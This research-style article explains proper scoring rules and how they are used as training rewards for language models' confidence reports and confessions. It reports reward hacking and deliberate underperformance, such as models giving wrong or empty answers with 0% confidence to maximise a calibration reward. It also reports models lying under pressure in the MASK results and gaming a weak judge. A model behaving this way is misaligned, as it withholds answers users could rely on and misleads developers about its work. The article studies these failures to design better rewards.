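# Proper scoring rules and incentive-compatible rewards for model confessions and uncertainty reports

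## How a training reward can favour or punish honest reports

A language model can comment on its own answers, for example by putting the chance that an answer is right at 70% or admitting that it skipped a step the user asked for. Truthful comments would help people decide whether to rely on an answer, but whether a model's comments are truthful depends largely on its training. Developers train a model partly by scoring its outputs, and it learns to produce the kind of comment that scores best. Some scoring methods favour truthful comments, while others favour confident ones whether or not they are true. Since at least 1950, statisticians have studied formulas for rewarding forecasters so that they do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. AI researchers now use the same formulas to build training rewards.

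Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe training in two phases. In pre-training, the model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to give the actual next word a higher probability. Much of the fine-tuning that follows is reinforcement learning. The model writes several outputs for the same prompt, a grader scores each one, and the program adjusts the numbers to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Human raters can do the grading, usually with help from a second model that learns to predict their ratings.

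The *task reward* is the score for the answer itself. The *judge*, or reward model, is the model or program that does the grading. It can be a script that compares a number with an answer key, or a language model that reads an essay and gives it 7 out of 10. A *report* is a model's statement about its own answer or conduct. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reproduces a typical request for a report on an answer. The model is given a question and its own earlier answer, and must put that answer in one of ten classes, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) gives an example of a report about conduct. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" without keeping to the counts, then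 reported the failure in a separate confession.

### Why a right-or-wrong score teaches guessing

For questions with a known answer, the usual task reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a 10% chance of guessing some fact, a guess earns 0.1 on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a stranger's birthday, where a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right and so still earns more on average than "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that if one of finitely many possible answers must be right, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about which answer it is, because at least one answer has a chance above zero.

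Training can teach a model to guess instead of abstaining even if the model never reasons about payoffs. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, and a model says "I don't know" to half of such questions and guesses at the rest. In 1,000 attempts it abstains 500 times and guesses 500 times, with 50 guesses right, so the average score is 0.05. Many reinforcement learning methods make an output more or less likely according to how far its score is above or below the average. The 50 right guesses contribute +0.95 each and the 450 wrong ones −0.05 each, for a total of +25 for guessing. The 500 abstentions contribute −0.05 each, for a total of −25. After enough rounds of training, the model stops saying "I don't know".

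Scoring by accuracy alone can favour a model that guesses over one that abstains. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model therefore had slightly higher accuracy, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

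In a more direct comparison, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models of late 2025 answer every SimpleQA question twice and abstain if they judged their two answers inconsistent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro's share of wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9% (calculated from the paper's scores), but its accuracy also fell, from 71% to 61%. Accuracy fell for the other three models too, so a developer who chose by accuracy would reject the method.

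It is less certain how much of the guessing in released models comes from this. Benchmarks are not training rewards, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations (confident falsehoods). Kalai and colleagues propose an indirect effect, in which developers choose data, architectures and algorithms by the scores that result. The same group's earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), makes this plausible: it examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The effect can also be direct, because according to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), the 1-or-0 score is itself the standard training reward for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer.

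### Grading a stated probability

A model that can state a probability has an option between bluffing and abstaining, but someone then has to grade that probability. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain. *Expected calibration error*, or ECE, measures how far a model falls short of this. It groups answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and 35 are right, a gap of 0.2. If it gives another 50 at 60% and 30 are right, the second gap is zero, and the ECE is 0.1.

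A model can reach an ECE of zero without showing its users which answers to trust. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that a model can do this by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. A model that is right on 60% of questions would report 60% each time. *AUROC* detects this problem because it measures the chance that a right answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting half. If two right answers have confidences of 90% and 60%, and two wrong ones have 70% and 20%, three of the four right-wrong pairs are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.75. The model that always reports 60% gets 0.5, which is no better than chance.

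ECE and AUROC are for inspecting a model. A reward needs to be *incentive-compatible*, which means that honest reporting is a best strategy under it. In a crude example, a model that has already given its answer must add "probably right" or "probably wrong", and it earns a point if the remark is correct. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, the first remark earns 0.7 on average and the second 0.3. If the chance is 10%, they earn 0.1 and 0.9. The honest remark earns more in both cases. The 1-or-0 score for answers is not incentive-compatible, because a model that doesn't know the answer does worse by admitting it than by guessing. The crude scheme only elicits a yes or no, and it relies on the answer being fixed beforehand. Eliciting an exact probability requires a more careful formula.

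### True, honest and rewarded

Suppose a model writes a program with a bug and reports that the program meets the specification. The report is false, but it is honest if the model is unaware of the bug and a lie if the model noticed it. If the judge overlooks the bug, the report can earn full marks in either case. People often confuse a report's accuracy, honesty and score, most commonly by treating accuracy as honesty.

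In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) set out to measure accuracy and honesty separately. They counted a model as accurate when its belief matched the truth, and honest when its statement matched its belief. They asked each model about a fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as its belief. They also asked in a setting that gave the model a reason to state something else. Across 27 models, training compute correlated positively with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). xAI's Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports a similar gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 86% for accuracy and 69% for honesty. All of these models are old by now, and MASK's automated pipeline agreed with human labels only 86% of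 the time, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between what a model believes and what it states. The gap matters because a reward for right answers acts on a model's beliefs and may not make it more likely to state them honestly.

Once a model has answered, the answer is right or wrong, but a confidence report of "70%" is not simply true or false. Damani and colleagues note that the uncertainty lies in the predictor, which has limited information or computing power. We can check such reports against outcomes only over many answers, by measuring calibration. But good calibration doesn't establish honesty, because a model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% is well calibrated, yet may well leave out information that separates its good answers from its bad ones.

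What it means for a model to believe something is an open question. The simplest definition is behavioural. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) takes one version from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which a model believes a claim if it consistently outputs that claim, or something like it, in reply to direct questions. Ren and colleagues use a similar definition. It is workable, but it creates a problem for reward design. If training has rewarded a falsehood on direct questions too, the falsehood counts as the model's belief and the model passes as honest.

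Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside the model for a representation that tracks the truth, is coherent, works the same way across subjects, and helps produce the output. They think the 2024 techniques for decoding such representations failed because they targeted the wrong thing. *Are language models rational?* (2024) raises the further difficulty that an internal state can represent something about the world without being a belief. A belief is defective if it is false, which need not be true of other representations.

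Degrees of belief are harder still to measure. Researchers estimate them by asking the model for a number, by reading the probability it assigns to a word such as "True", or by sampling many answers and counting how often they agree. Matta and colleagues tried all three on one mid-sized model from the Qwen family. Sampling separated right from wrong answers best, with an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.56 for stated numbers and 0.60 for word probabilities. The stated numbers for rival answers to the same question should add up to 1, but on average they missed that total by about 5. Sampling also produced errors. On 31% of two-step questions, it gave the whole question a higher confidence than the second step alone, which is impossible for coherent probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that whether stated numbers or word probabilities look better can depend on how one measures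 them, even for identical answers.

There may be no single number inside the model that an honest report could match. If there isn't, calling a reported probability honest has to mean something weaker, perhaps that it uses whatever information the model has about its own answer.

A training reward alters a model whether or not the model wants anything, as it did with the model that stopped saying "I don't know". A scoring formula that pays people, by contrast, draws out a person's real probabilities because she wants the money. Herrmann and Levinstein object that a language model cannot receive payment, and that it is unclear whether it would care. This is a good objection to promising a model money in a prompt, but it doesn't apply to a training reward. If we know which behaviour a reward is incentive-compatible with, we know which behaviour scores best and so where training tends to lead,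 though training may not get there. For example, a model that never says "30%" during training cannot be rewarded for saying it. The reward also doesn't determine how the model produces the behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein compare evolution, which selected people for reproductive success and, as a by-product, produced creatures that track the truth in some domains some of the time.

### What the designer can compare a report with

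Honest reports are easiest to reward when someone can check the answer. Damani and colleagues trained a model on 20,000 factual questions and tested each answer by exact match with the key. Programs can check whether two mathematical expressions are equal, and tests can check a software patch. Once an answer is marked 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, a designer can score any probability the model stated beforehand. But the check can be wrong. In four of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues surveyed, a language model grades the answers and may sometimes accept a bluff.

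The reward often has to come from a fallible judge, because no answer key records whether a model took a shortcut or followed the spirit of an instruction. Confessions usually fall in this category because, as OpenAI explains, a developer who knew for certain that the model had broken a rule could penalise the breach directly and would not need a confession. The judge therefore has to assess the confession on the evidence it contains, and OpenAI assumes that a true account is generally easier to write than a false one consistent enough to pass. Judges can also be gamed. When OpenAI deliberately trained a model against a weak judge, that judge rated the model's answers as increasingly accurate while a stronger evaluator found them getting worse.

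Sometimes a designer has neither an answer key nor a trustworthy judge, and can only compare a model's answer with those of other models. Agreement between them is some evidence that an answer is right. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes a 2023 proposal by Zhang and colleagues to compare answers across different models, because different models often err differently. *Peer prediction* methods turn this kind of comparison into a reward by scoring a report on how well it helps to predict the reports of others. These comparisons depend on the models making different errors. If most of them picked up the same popular mistake from the same web pages, a model with the right answer will disagree with the rest, and a reward for plain agreement would train it to repeat the mistake.

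## Choosing a scoring rule for a stated probability

If a model states how likely its answer is to be right, and an answer key then settles whether it is, the designer still needs a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns the stated probability and the outcome into a score. Weather services had already faced this choice. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that forecasters could improve their scores by "hedging" or "playing the system", and so forecast something other than what they expected. He found a score for probability forecasts that gave them no reason to do this.

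### Proper and strictly proper rules

Let p be the model's belief that its answer is right, and q the probability it reports. The rule pays S(q, 1) if the answer is right and S(q, 0) if it is wrong, so the expected score is

p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0).

A rule is *proper* if, for every belief p, no report has a higher expected score than the honest report q = p. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a lower expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the idea back at least to I. J. Good in 1952, and the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

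A scoring rule that is proper but not strictly proper can give a model little reason to report its true belief. A reward that ignores the report is proper because every report gets the same expected reward. The zero-one score, which is 1 if the outcome reported as more likely occurs and 0 otherwise, is also proper but not strictly proper. Under this score, a model with a belief of 70% gets the same expected score whether it reports 51%, 70% or 99%.

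### The Brier score

The *Brier score* is the squared difference (q − y)², where the outcome y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is a penalty, so a training reward uses it with a minus sign. The average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

If a model believes a claim has probability p and reports q, its average Brier penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)², since both sides multiply out to p − 2pq + q². The report affects only the term (p − q)², which is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper, and a misreport adds (p − q)² to the average penalty. With a belief of 0.7, an honest report has an average penalty of 0.21. A report of 0.9 raises it by 0.04, to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

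The other term, p(1 − p), is the penalty that an honest reporter still receives for being unsure. It rewards the model for distinguishing answers that are likely to be right from those that are not, which a reward for calibration alone would not do. The model that reports its overall accuracy of 60% for every answer has an average Brier penalty of 0.24. If it can distinguish the half of its answers with a 90% chance of being right from the half with a 30% chance, and reports those probabilities, the average penalty falls to 0.15.

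Brier's example has ten forecasts, and it rained on three of those occasions. His original formula adds the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the values used here. A forecaster would have scored 0.42 by saying 30% every time, 0.44 by saying 20%, and 0.60 by saying 0%. The actual forecasts, which varied with the weather conditions, scored 0.19.

### The log and spherical scores

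The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened: ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Higher is better, and the best possible score is 0. Gneiting and Raftery credit it to Good's 1952 paper. Its expected value is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and as q rises this changes at the rate

p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) = (p − q) / (q(1 − q)).

The rate is positive while q is below p and negative once q is above it, so the expected score peaks at q = p. Subtracting the expected score of a report q from that of the honest report gives the cost of the misreport:

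p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Under the logarithmic score, the expected score lost by misreporting a belief is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At a belief of 0.7, the honest report averages −0.611 and a report of 0.9 averages −0.765, so the misreport lowers the expected score by about 0.154.

The *spherical score* is less common. It gives q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) for a right answer and (1 − q)/√(q² + (1 − q)²) for a wrong one. It is strictly proper, which we can show by treating the report as the vector (q, 1 − q) and the belief as the vector (p, 1 − p). Dividing by the square root scales the report vector to length 1, so only its direction affects the score. The expected score is then the length of the belief vector times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. This is highest when they point in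 the same direction, which happens only if q = p.

### An improper rule that looks reasonable

The absolute difference |q − y| seems a natural way to measure a forecaster's error, and perhaps a simpler one than the square. Its average is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q.

For a belief of 0.7 and a report of q, the average absolute error is 0.7 − 0.4q, which falls as q rises. The honest report of 0.7 has an average error of 0.42, a report of 0.9 has 0.34, and a report of 1 has 0.30. The best report is 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it, while at exactly one half all reports tie. A model trained on this score would learn to claim certainty in one direction or the other, even if it started with well-graded probabilities.

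Gneiting and Raftery discuss the same rule as a reward, the linear score, which equals the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. They prove it improper, despite its "intuitive appeal". Such rules still appear in AI training. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, describe a recent proposal to penalise the absolute difference between stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, and point out that it is not a proper rule. The smoothing might reduce the distortion in reported confidence. If it averages over many attempts at the same question, the target is close to the true success rate, and so is the best report.

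People learn to exploit improper rules with experience. Bessler (1989) ran a laboratory experiment with subjects screened for valuing rewards in proportion to their size. Over many rounds of forecasting under an improper rule, they behaved as the theory predicts, but inexperienced subjects sometimes missed the best strategy early on. A developer who checks a model early in training could likewise find reports that look honest even though the rule is improper.

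### Every proper rule comes from a convex function

The proper rules above share one construction. Draw a curve G over the beliefs from 0 to 1 that is *convex*, which means that it bends upwards and none of its tangent lines rises above it. The report q selects the tangent that touches the curve at q. A right answer earns the height of that line at the right-hand end of the graph, and a wrong answer earns its height at the left-hand end. If G′(q) is the slope, the two payments are

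S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)

S(q, 0) = G(q) − qG′(q).

Weighting the two scores by p and 1 − p gives the expected score, which is the height at p of the tangent at q, G(q) + (p − q)G′(q). A tangent cannot rise above the curve, so the expected score is at most G(p), and an honest report of p reaches that maximum. If the curve has no straight stretches, no other report does. A misreport lowers the expected score by the vertical gap at p between the curve and the tangent at q.

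The Brier score comes from the curve G(p) = p² − p. The tangent at p = 0.9 touches the curve at −0.09 and has slope 0.8, so its height at p = 0.7 is −0.25. The curve's height at 0.7 is −0.21, which is above the tangent by the same 0.04 as before. The zero-one score comes from a V-shaped curve, the larger of p and 1 − p. All points on the same arm of the V share a tangent, which is why reports on the same side of 0.5 tie.

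Conversely, every proper rule comes from a convex function. For any fixed report, the expected score is a straight line in the belief p. Under a proper rule, the honest report maximizes the expected score at every belief, so the honest reporter's expected score, G(p), is the maximum of these lines at each p. G is therefore convex, because the maximum of a set of straight lines always is. So designing a proper rule means choosing a convex function, and any convex function will do, apart from some technical conditions on infinite scores.

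John McCarthy published the first general version of this result in 1956. In a letter, McCarthy (1981) recalled that he had asked how to pay a weatherman so that he "will tell you his actual subjective probabilities". He also admitted that Gleason had found an error in the case of two possible weathers, which he never followed up. In 1971, Leonard Savage gave another version, and Hendrickson and Buehler generalised McCarthy's result in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits the complete characterisation to the 2007 version of Gneiting and Raftery's paper, which also covers the two-outcome case used here.

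### What the choice of function changes

All strictly proper rules have the same best report, but they differ in the cost of missing it. For a model with a belief of 0.7, the average costs are:

| Report | Brier | Log | Spherical | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.082 | 0.054 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.040 | 0.154 | 0.033 | −0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.084 | 0.778 | 0.059 | −0.116 |
| 1 | 0.090 | infinite | 0.062 | −0.12 |

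A negative cost is a gain from misreporting. Comparisons make sense within a column but not across a row, because the scale of a rule is arbitrary. As *The geometry of proper scoring rules* sets out, multiplying a rule by a constant multiplies every misreport cost by that constant, and adding an amount that depends only on the outcome changes none of them. (Adding a reward for correctness is harmless in this sense only while the answer is fixed.)

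If a model believes its answer has a 0.7 probability of being correct, the log score gives a report of 0.9 almost twice the expected penalty of a report of 0.5. The spherical score penalizes the report of 0.5 more. The Brier score penalizes both equally, because its expected penalty for believing p and reporting q is proportional to (p − q)². According to Gneiting and Raftery, Savage showed that the penalty must take this form if it is always the same for believing p and reporting q as for believing q and reporting p.

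These differences come from how sharply G curves at each point. Suppose each user acts on an answer only if the model's stated confidence is above her own threshold. A report of 0.9 in place of 0.7 misleads a user whose threshold is 0.8, but makes no difference to those with thresholds of 0.6 or 0.95. Gneiting and Raftery describe a result by Schervish that every proper rule can be written as a weighting of such thresholds, where the weight is the curvature of G. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. The log score weights a threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at one half and about 101 at 0.99. It suits uses where the difference between 99% and 99.9% matters, such as approving thousands of routine transactions. The extra weight on extreme thresholds doesn't help a user who only wants to know whether an answer needs checking.

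McCarthy's weatherman could also run experiments at his own expense, and McCarthy wanted him to run the ones his customer would choose to pay for. McCarthy's solution was in effect to sell him the customer's business, along with a fair side bet on the weather, so that the weatherman had as much at stake in his score as the customer had in the decision.

Tan and colleagues build rules that deliberately penalize overstatement and understatement unequally. One of them gives a reward of c for a right answer at confidence c, and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. At a belief of 0.7, overstating by 0.2 lowers the expected reward by 0.130, while understating by 0.2 lowers it by 0.047. The log score penalizes errors towards 0 or 1 more than equal errors towards 0.5, so at a belief of 0.3 it penalizes understatement more. This hybrid rule penalizes overstatement more at every belief, and other rules in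 the same family penalize understatement more. A perfect reporter would give the same reports under all of them, so the asymmetry matters only because training will leave some error.

Any smooth scoring rule gives only a weak incentive to correct small misreports. A misreport of 10 points raises the expected Brier loss by 0.01, but a misreport of 2 points raises it by only 0.0004. Single outcomes are also noisy. If a model believes 70% and reports 80%, its loss is 0.05 lower than with an honest report when the answer is right and 0.15 higher when it is wrong. The average extra loss equals its standard error only after about 84 such answers, or about 2,100 if the model reports 72%. A more sharply curved rule hardly helps, because for small misreports the curvature increases the noise as much as the expected loss. We should therefore expect this kind of training to remove gross overconfidence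 much sooner than it teaches a model to tell 70% from 72%.

### Bounds, clipping and grids

The Brier penalty for one answer is at most 1, but the log penalty has no upper limit. For a wrong answer, the log penalty is 4.6 at 99% confidence, 6.9 at 99.9%, and infinite at 100%, so one overconfident error can outweigh hundreds of good reports in an average. Damani and colleagues have another reason to require a bounded rule, which applies when training also rewards correct answers.

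Designers who still want the log score can clip it, and Tan and colleagues list a clipped version among the rewards already in use. One method is to move every report above 99% down to 99%, and every report below 1% up to 1%, before computing the score. The worst score is then about −4.6, and honesty is still a best strategy, although the model no longer has a reason to distinguish 99% from 99.9%. Cutting off the score at −4.6 instead makes the rule improper, because a wrong answer at 100% is penalized no more than one at 99%, while a right answer at 100% scores higher. A model with a belief of 98% would average −0.092 by reporting 100% and −0.098 by reporting 98%.

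Normalising a score can cause the same kind of problem. Forecasters often divide their improvement over a reference forecast by the improvement a perfect forecast would have made. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these *skill scores* are generally improper even if the underlying rule is proper. In an extreme case, with a single forecast, the Brier score and a reference of 30%, a forecaster who believes 70% does best by reporting 30%, because the formula magnifies her penalty if the event doesn't happen. The distortion becomes negligible when the score averages many forecasts, but a training program that normalised each answer separately would keep all of it.

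Models usually state confidence in whole percentages, so a model may be unable to report its exact probability. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) handles this with a version of the Brier score. It takes the probability that the model gives to each of the tokens 0 to 100 (tokens are the units in which a model writes), computes the squared error each token would incur, and averages these errors, weighted by the model's probabilities. The average is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the token nearest to its true chance of being right, for example 67 for a chance of 0.667. Rounding to whole percentages adds at most 0.000025 to the expected squared error. The paper also uses a scale of ten levels, where rounding can add up to about 0.003, still less than a misreport of 6 percentage points adds.

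Under other rules, the best report is not always the nearest allowed value. Tan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that it is one of the two allowed values on either side of the model's true belief. Suppose a model may only report multiples of 10% and its belief is 4%. Its best report is 0% under the Brier score but 10% under the log score, because under the log score a report of 0% would score minus infinity if the answer were right.

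### What the theorem assumes

The proofs compare expected scores, so they apply to a reporter who cares only about her expected score. People often care about other things too, such as avoiding a bad result. Suppose a forecaster is paid 1 minus her Brier penalty in dollars, and her satisfaction grows with the square root of the money. If she believes the event has a 70% chance, she does best by reporting about 65%, which reduces her loss if the event doesn't happen. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* makes the general point that a proper rule can reveal a person's belief only if one knows everything that shapes that person's attitude to uncertainty.

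Reinforcement learning comes closer to the assumption, since its usual objective is the average reward. But if the training program converts scores to ranks or caps large penalties, the model is no longer trained on the rule that the designer proved proper.

When a person maximises her expected score, p is her own belief, but a training program uses actual outcomes, so p is the rate at which answers of that kind turn out to be right. Li and colleagues define it as a true probability of correctness. Training therefore pushes reports towards success rates, as far as the model can tell its answers apart. If the model had a badly calibrated prior belief, a proper rule would favour the report that corrects it over the one that expresses it.

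The theorem further assumes that the reporter cannot affect the outcome. McCarthy's weatherman cannot change the weather, but a language model writes the answer whose correctness it then predicts, so it could make a low prediction more accurate by writing a worse answer. Finally, the theorem assumes that someone records the outcome correctly. If a judge marks some wrong answers as right, the model maximizes its expected score by reporting the probability that the judge will mark the answer right.

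## Combining the confidence reward with the reward for the answer

If the Brier score is the entire reward, a model can get a perfect score on every question by writing gibberish and putting its confidence at 0%. The gibberish is certain to be wrong, so the report is accurate and the penalty is zero. A real attempt with a 70% chance of being right has an average penalty of 0.21, even if the model honestly reports 70%.

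A model that reports its confidence honestly has an average penalty of p(1 − p), where p is its chance of being right. This penalty is highest when p is one half and zero when p is 0 or 1. A model can seldom be certain that it is right, so the more reliable way to avoid the penalty is to give an answer it knows is wrong and report zero confidence. On hard questions, even a small improvement in the answer increases its average penalty. If p rises from 30% to 40%, for example, the penalty rises from 0.21 to 0.24.

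Damani and colleagues took a model with 63% accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two different paragraphs, and trained it further on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. Its Brier score and ECE were both a perfect 0.00, so a developer who checked only calibration would have thought the training had succeeded.

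One remedy is to apply the confidence reward only to the part of the output where the model discusses and states its confidence. When Damani and colleagues did this, accuracy stayed at 62%, since the reward no longer reinforced the text of bad answers. But this doesn't train the model to answer questions, so a developer has to do that separately. Damani and colleagues preferred a single reward for both the answer and the confidence.

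### Correctness minus the Brier score

Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds 1 for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − p) + (p − q)²] = p² − (p − q)².

An honest report makes the last term zero and gives an average reward of p², which is higher than the average for any other report. Because p² rises with p, a model that reports honestly gets a higher average reward when its answer is more likely to be correct.

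Suppose a model is choosing between an answer with a 60% chance of being right and one with a 30% chance. With honest confidence reports, the first earns 0.36 on average and the second 0.09. If the model gives the first answer but claims 90% confidence, it earns 0.27 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns nothing. If an answer has probability p of being right, no confidence report can earn more than p² on average. Since p² is largest for the answer most likely to be right, the best output is that answer with an honest report, as Damani and colleagues prove.

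The theorem gives the direction of the incentive but not its strength. Raising the chance of being right from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the average reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A plain correctness reward would add 0.10 in both cases. So RLCR never rewards a model for answering worse, but it gives the model less reason to improve on questions it mostly gets wrong.

### When the confidence term is too heavy

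The result depends on the weight of the Brier term. If a designer doubles it, perhaps to get better calibration, an honest report earns

p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p.

At p = 0.3, the expected reward is 0.18 − 0.30 = −0.12. The model does better by deliberately answering wrong and reporting 0% confidence, which earns 0. The same is true whenever p is below one half.

Tan and colleagues call this *confidence reward hacking*. The model answers wrongly on purpose, or abstains where an abstention counts as wrong, and states a low confidence because this gets a higher reward than trying to answer correctly. The confidence report is honest, but the user loses an answer that had a 30% chance of being right.

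Adding the log score to the correctness reward causes the same problem over a wider range. An honest report then earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative until p reaches about 0.65. The average rewards for an honest attempt are:

| Chance of being right | Correctness − Brier | Correctness − 2 × Brier | Correctness + log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
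| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

A deliberate error at 0% earns 0 under all three, so each negative entry marks a question on which giving up pays better.

With the log score, a larger bonus for correctness reduces the problem but never removes it. Raising the bonus from 1 to 5 lowers the threshold from 65% to about 2%. Damani and colleagues prove that a bonus is large enough only if, at every confidence level p, it is at least the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one. For the Brier score this difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1. For the log score it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero. This is why they require a bounded rule.

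### Conditions for a safe pair of rewards

Tan and colleagues generalise the theorem to rewards where the bonus for a right answer can itself depend on the stated confidence. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. They call the pair *non-hackable* if honest reporting is a best strategy and an honest reporter's average reward never falls as its chance of being right rises. For smooth functions, this holds exactly when three conditions are met:

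1. The ratios f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c are equal at every confidence between 0 and 1.
2. Their common value, h(c), is never positive.
3. As confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The average reward is p·f(c) + (1 − p)·g(c). An honest report is best only if the slope of this reward is zero at c = p, so p·f′(p) + (1 − p)·g′(p) = 0. Rearranging this equation gives the equal ratios in the first condition. The second condition makes c = p a maximum instead of a minimum, and also means that f never falls and g never rises as the stated confidence goes up.

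The third condition prevents hacking. An honest reporter earns p·f(p) + (1 − p)·g(p) on average, and the slope of this reward is f(p) − g(p) because the first condition cancels the other terms. This difference is smallest at zero confidence, so if it isn't negative there, it isn't negative anywhere. If h is also strictly negative, honesty is the only best strategy and a better answer always earns more on average.

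A designer can therefore check a proper rule for hacking by comparing its rewards at confidence zero, where a right answer must score at least as high as a wrong one. Correctness minus Brier gives 0 for both, so it only just passes. Doubling the Brier term gives −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so that rule fails. The plain correctness reward passes with 1 and 0, but its h is zero everywhere, so it gives the model no reason to report its confidence honestly.

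The log score can also pass if the designer limits the range of confidence the model can report. Tan and colleagues gave it a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, and set the minimum confidence at 1/202. At that minimum, a right answer earns exactly 0 and a wrong one earns slightly less, so the model no longer gains by answering wrong on purpose.

Some developers want a model to decline rather than speculate when its confidence is below a threshold t. For this, Tan and colleagues suggest subtracting f(t) from the reward for right answers and g(t) from the reward for wrong ones. This doesn't seem to work as intended. With t = 0.5, it turns the RLCR reward into the Brier score alone plus 0.25, so a deliberate error earns 0.25, while an honest attempt with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.09 on average. Above the threshold, a better answer earns more than a slightly worse one, but answering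 doesn't earn more than giving up. Weighting the Brier term in the RLCR reward by 1/(1 − t) would instead put the break-even point at t. For t = 0.5, that means doubling the Brier term.

### Does hacking happen in training?

A reward can favor a hack that the model never finds. Damani and colleagues first tested the log score on an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options, and had to predict the next draw and state its confidence. It could also answer −1, an invalid option, with 0% confidence. Under RLCR, the model predicted 34% of draws correctly. With the log score in place of the Brier score, it soon answered −1 almost every time, and its accuracy was zero.

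They saw no such collapse on HotpotQA, where the model trained with the log score had 59.5% accuracy, against 62.1% for RLCR. They concluded that hacking depends on the data and probably on model size. But the test questions came with both relevant paragraphs, whereas two-thirds of the training questions lacked one or both. A model that gave up only on questions with missing paragraphs might have looked normal on this test.

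Tan and colleagues looked for exactly this kind of selective hacking. They trained three small models: Qwen 2.5 (3B), Qwen 3 (4B) and Google's Gemma 4 (E2B). The data were two sets of mathematics problems, BigMath and DeepMath-103K, along with HotpotQA and a modified HotpotQA from which they had removed two source paragraphs at random. Only Qwen 2.5 went through all four datasets. Its accuracy, in per cent, on some of the easy and hard questions was:

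| Training reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, easy | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32 | 53 | 42 | 63 | 21 |
| Brier or log score only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 32 | 0 | 0 | 53 | 10 |
| Correctness + log | 27 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log | 31 | 53 | 43 | 63 | 21 |
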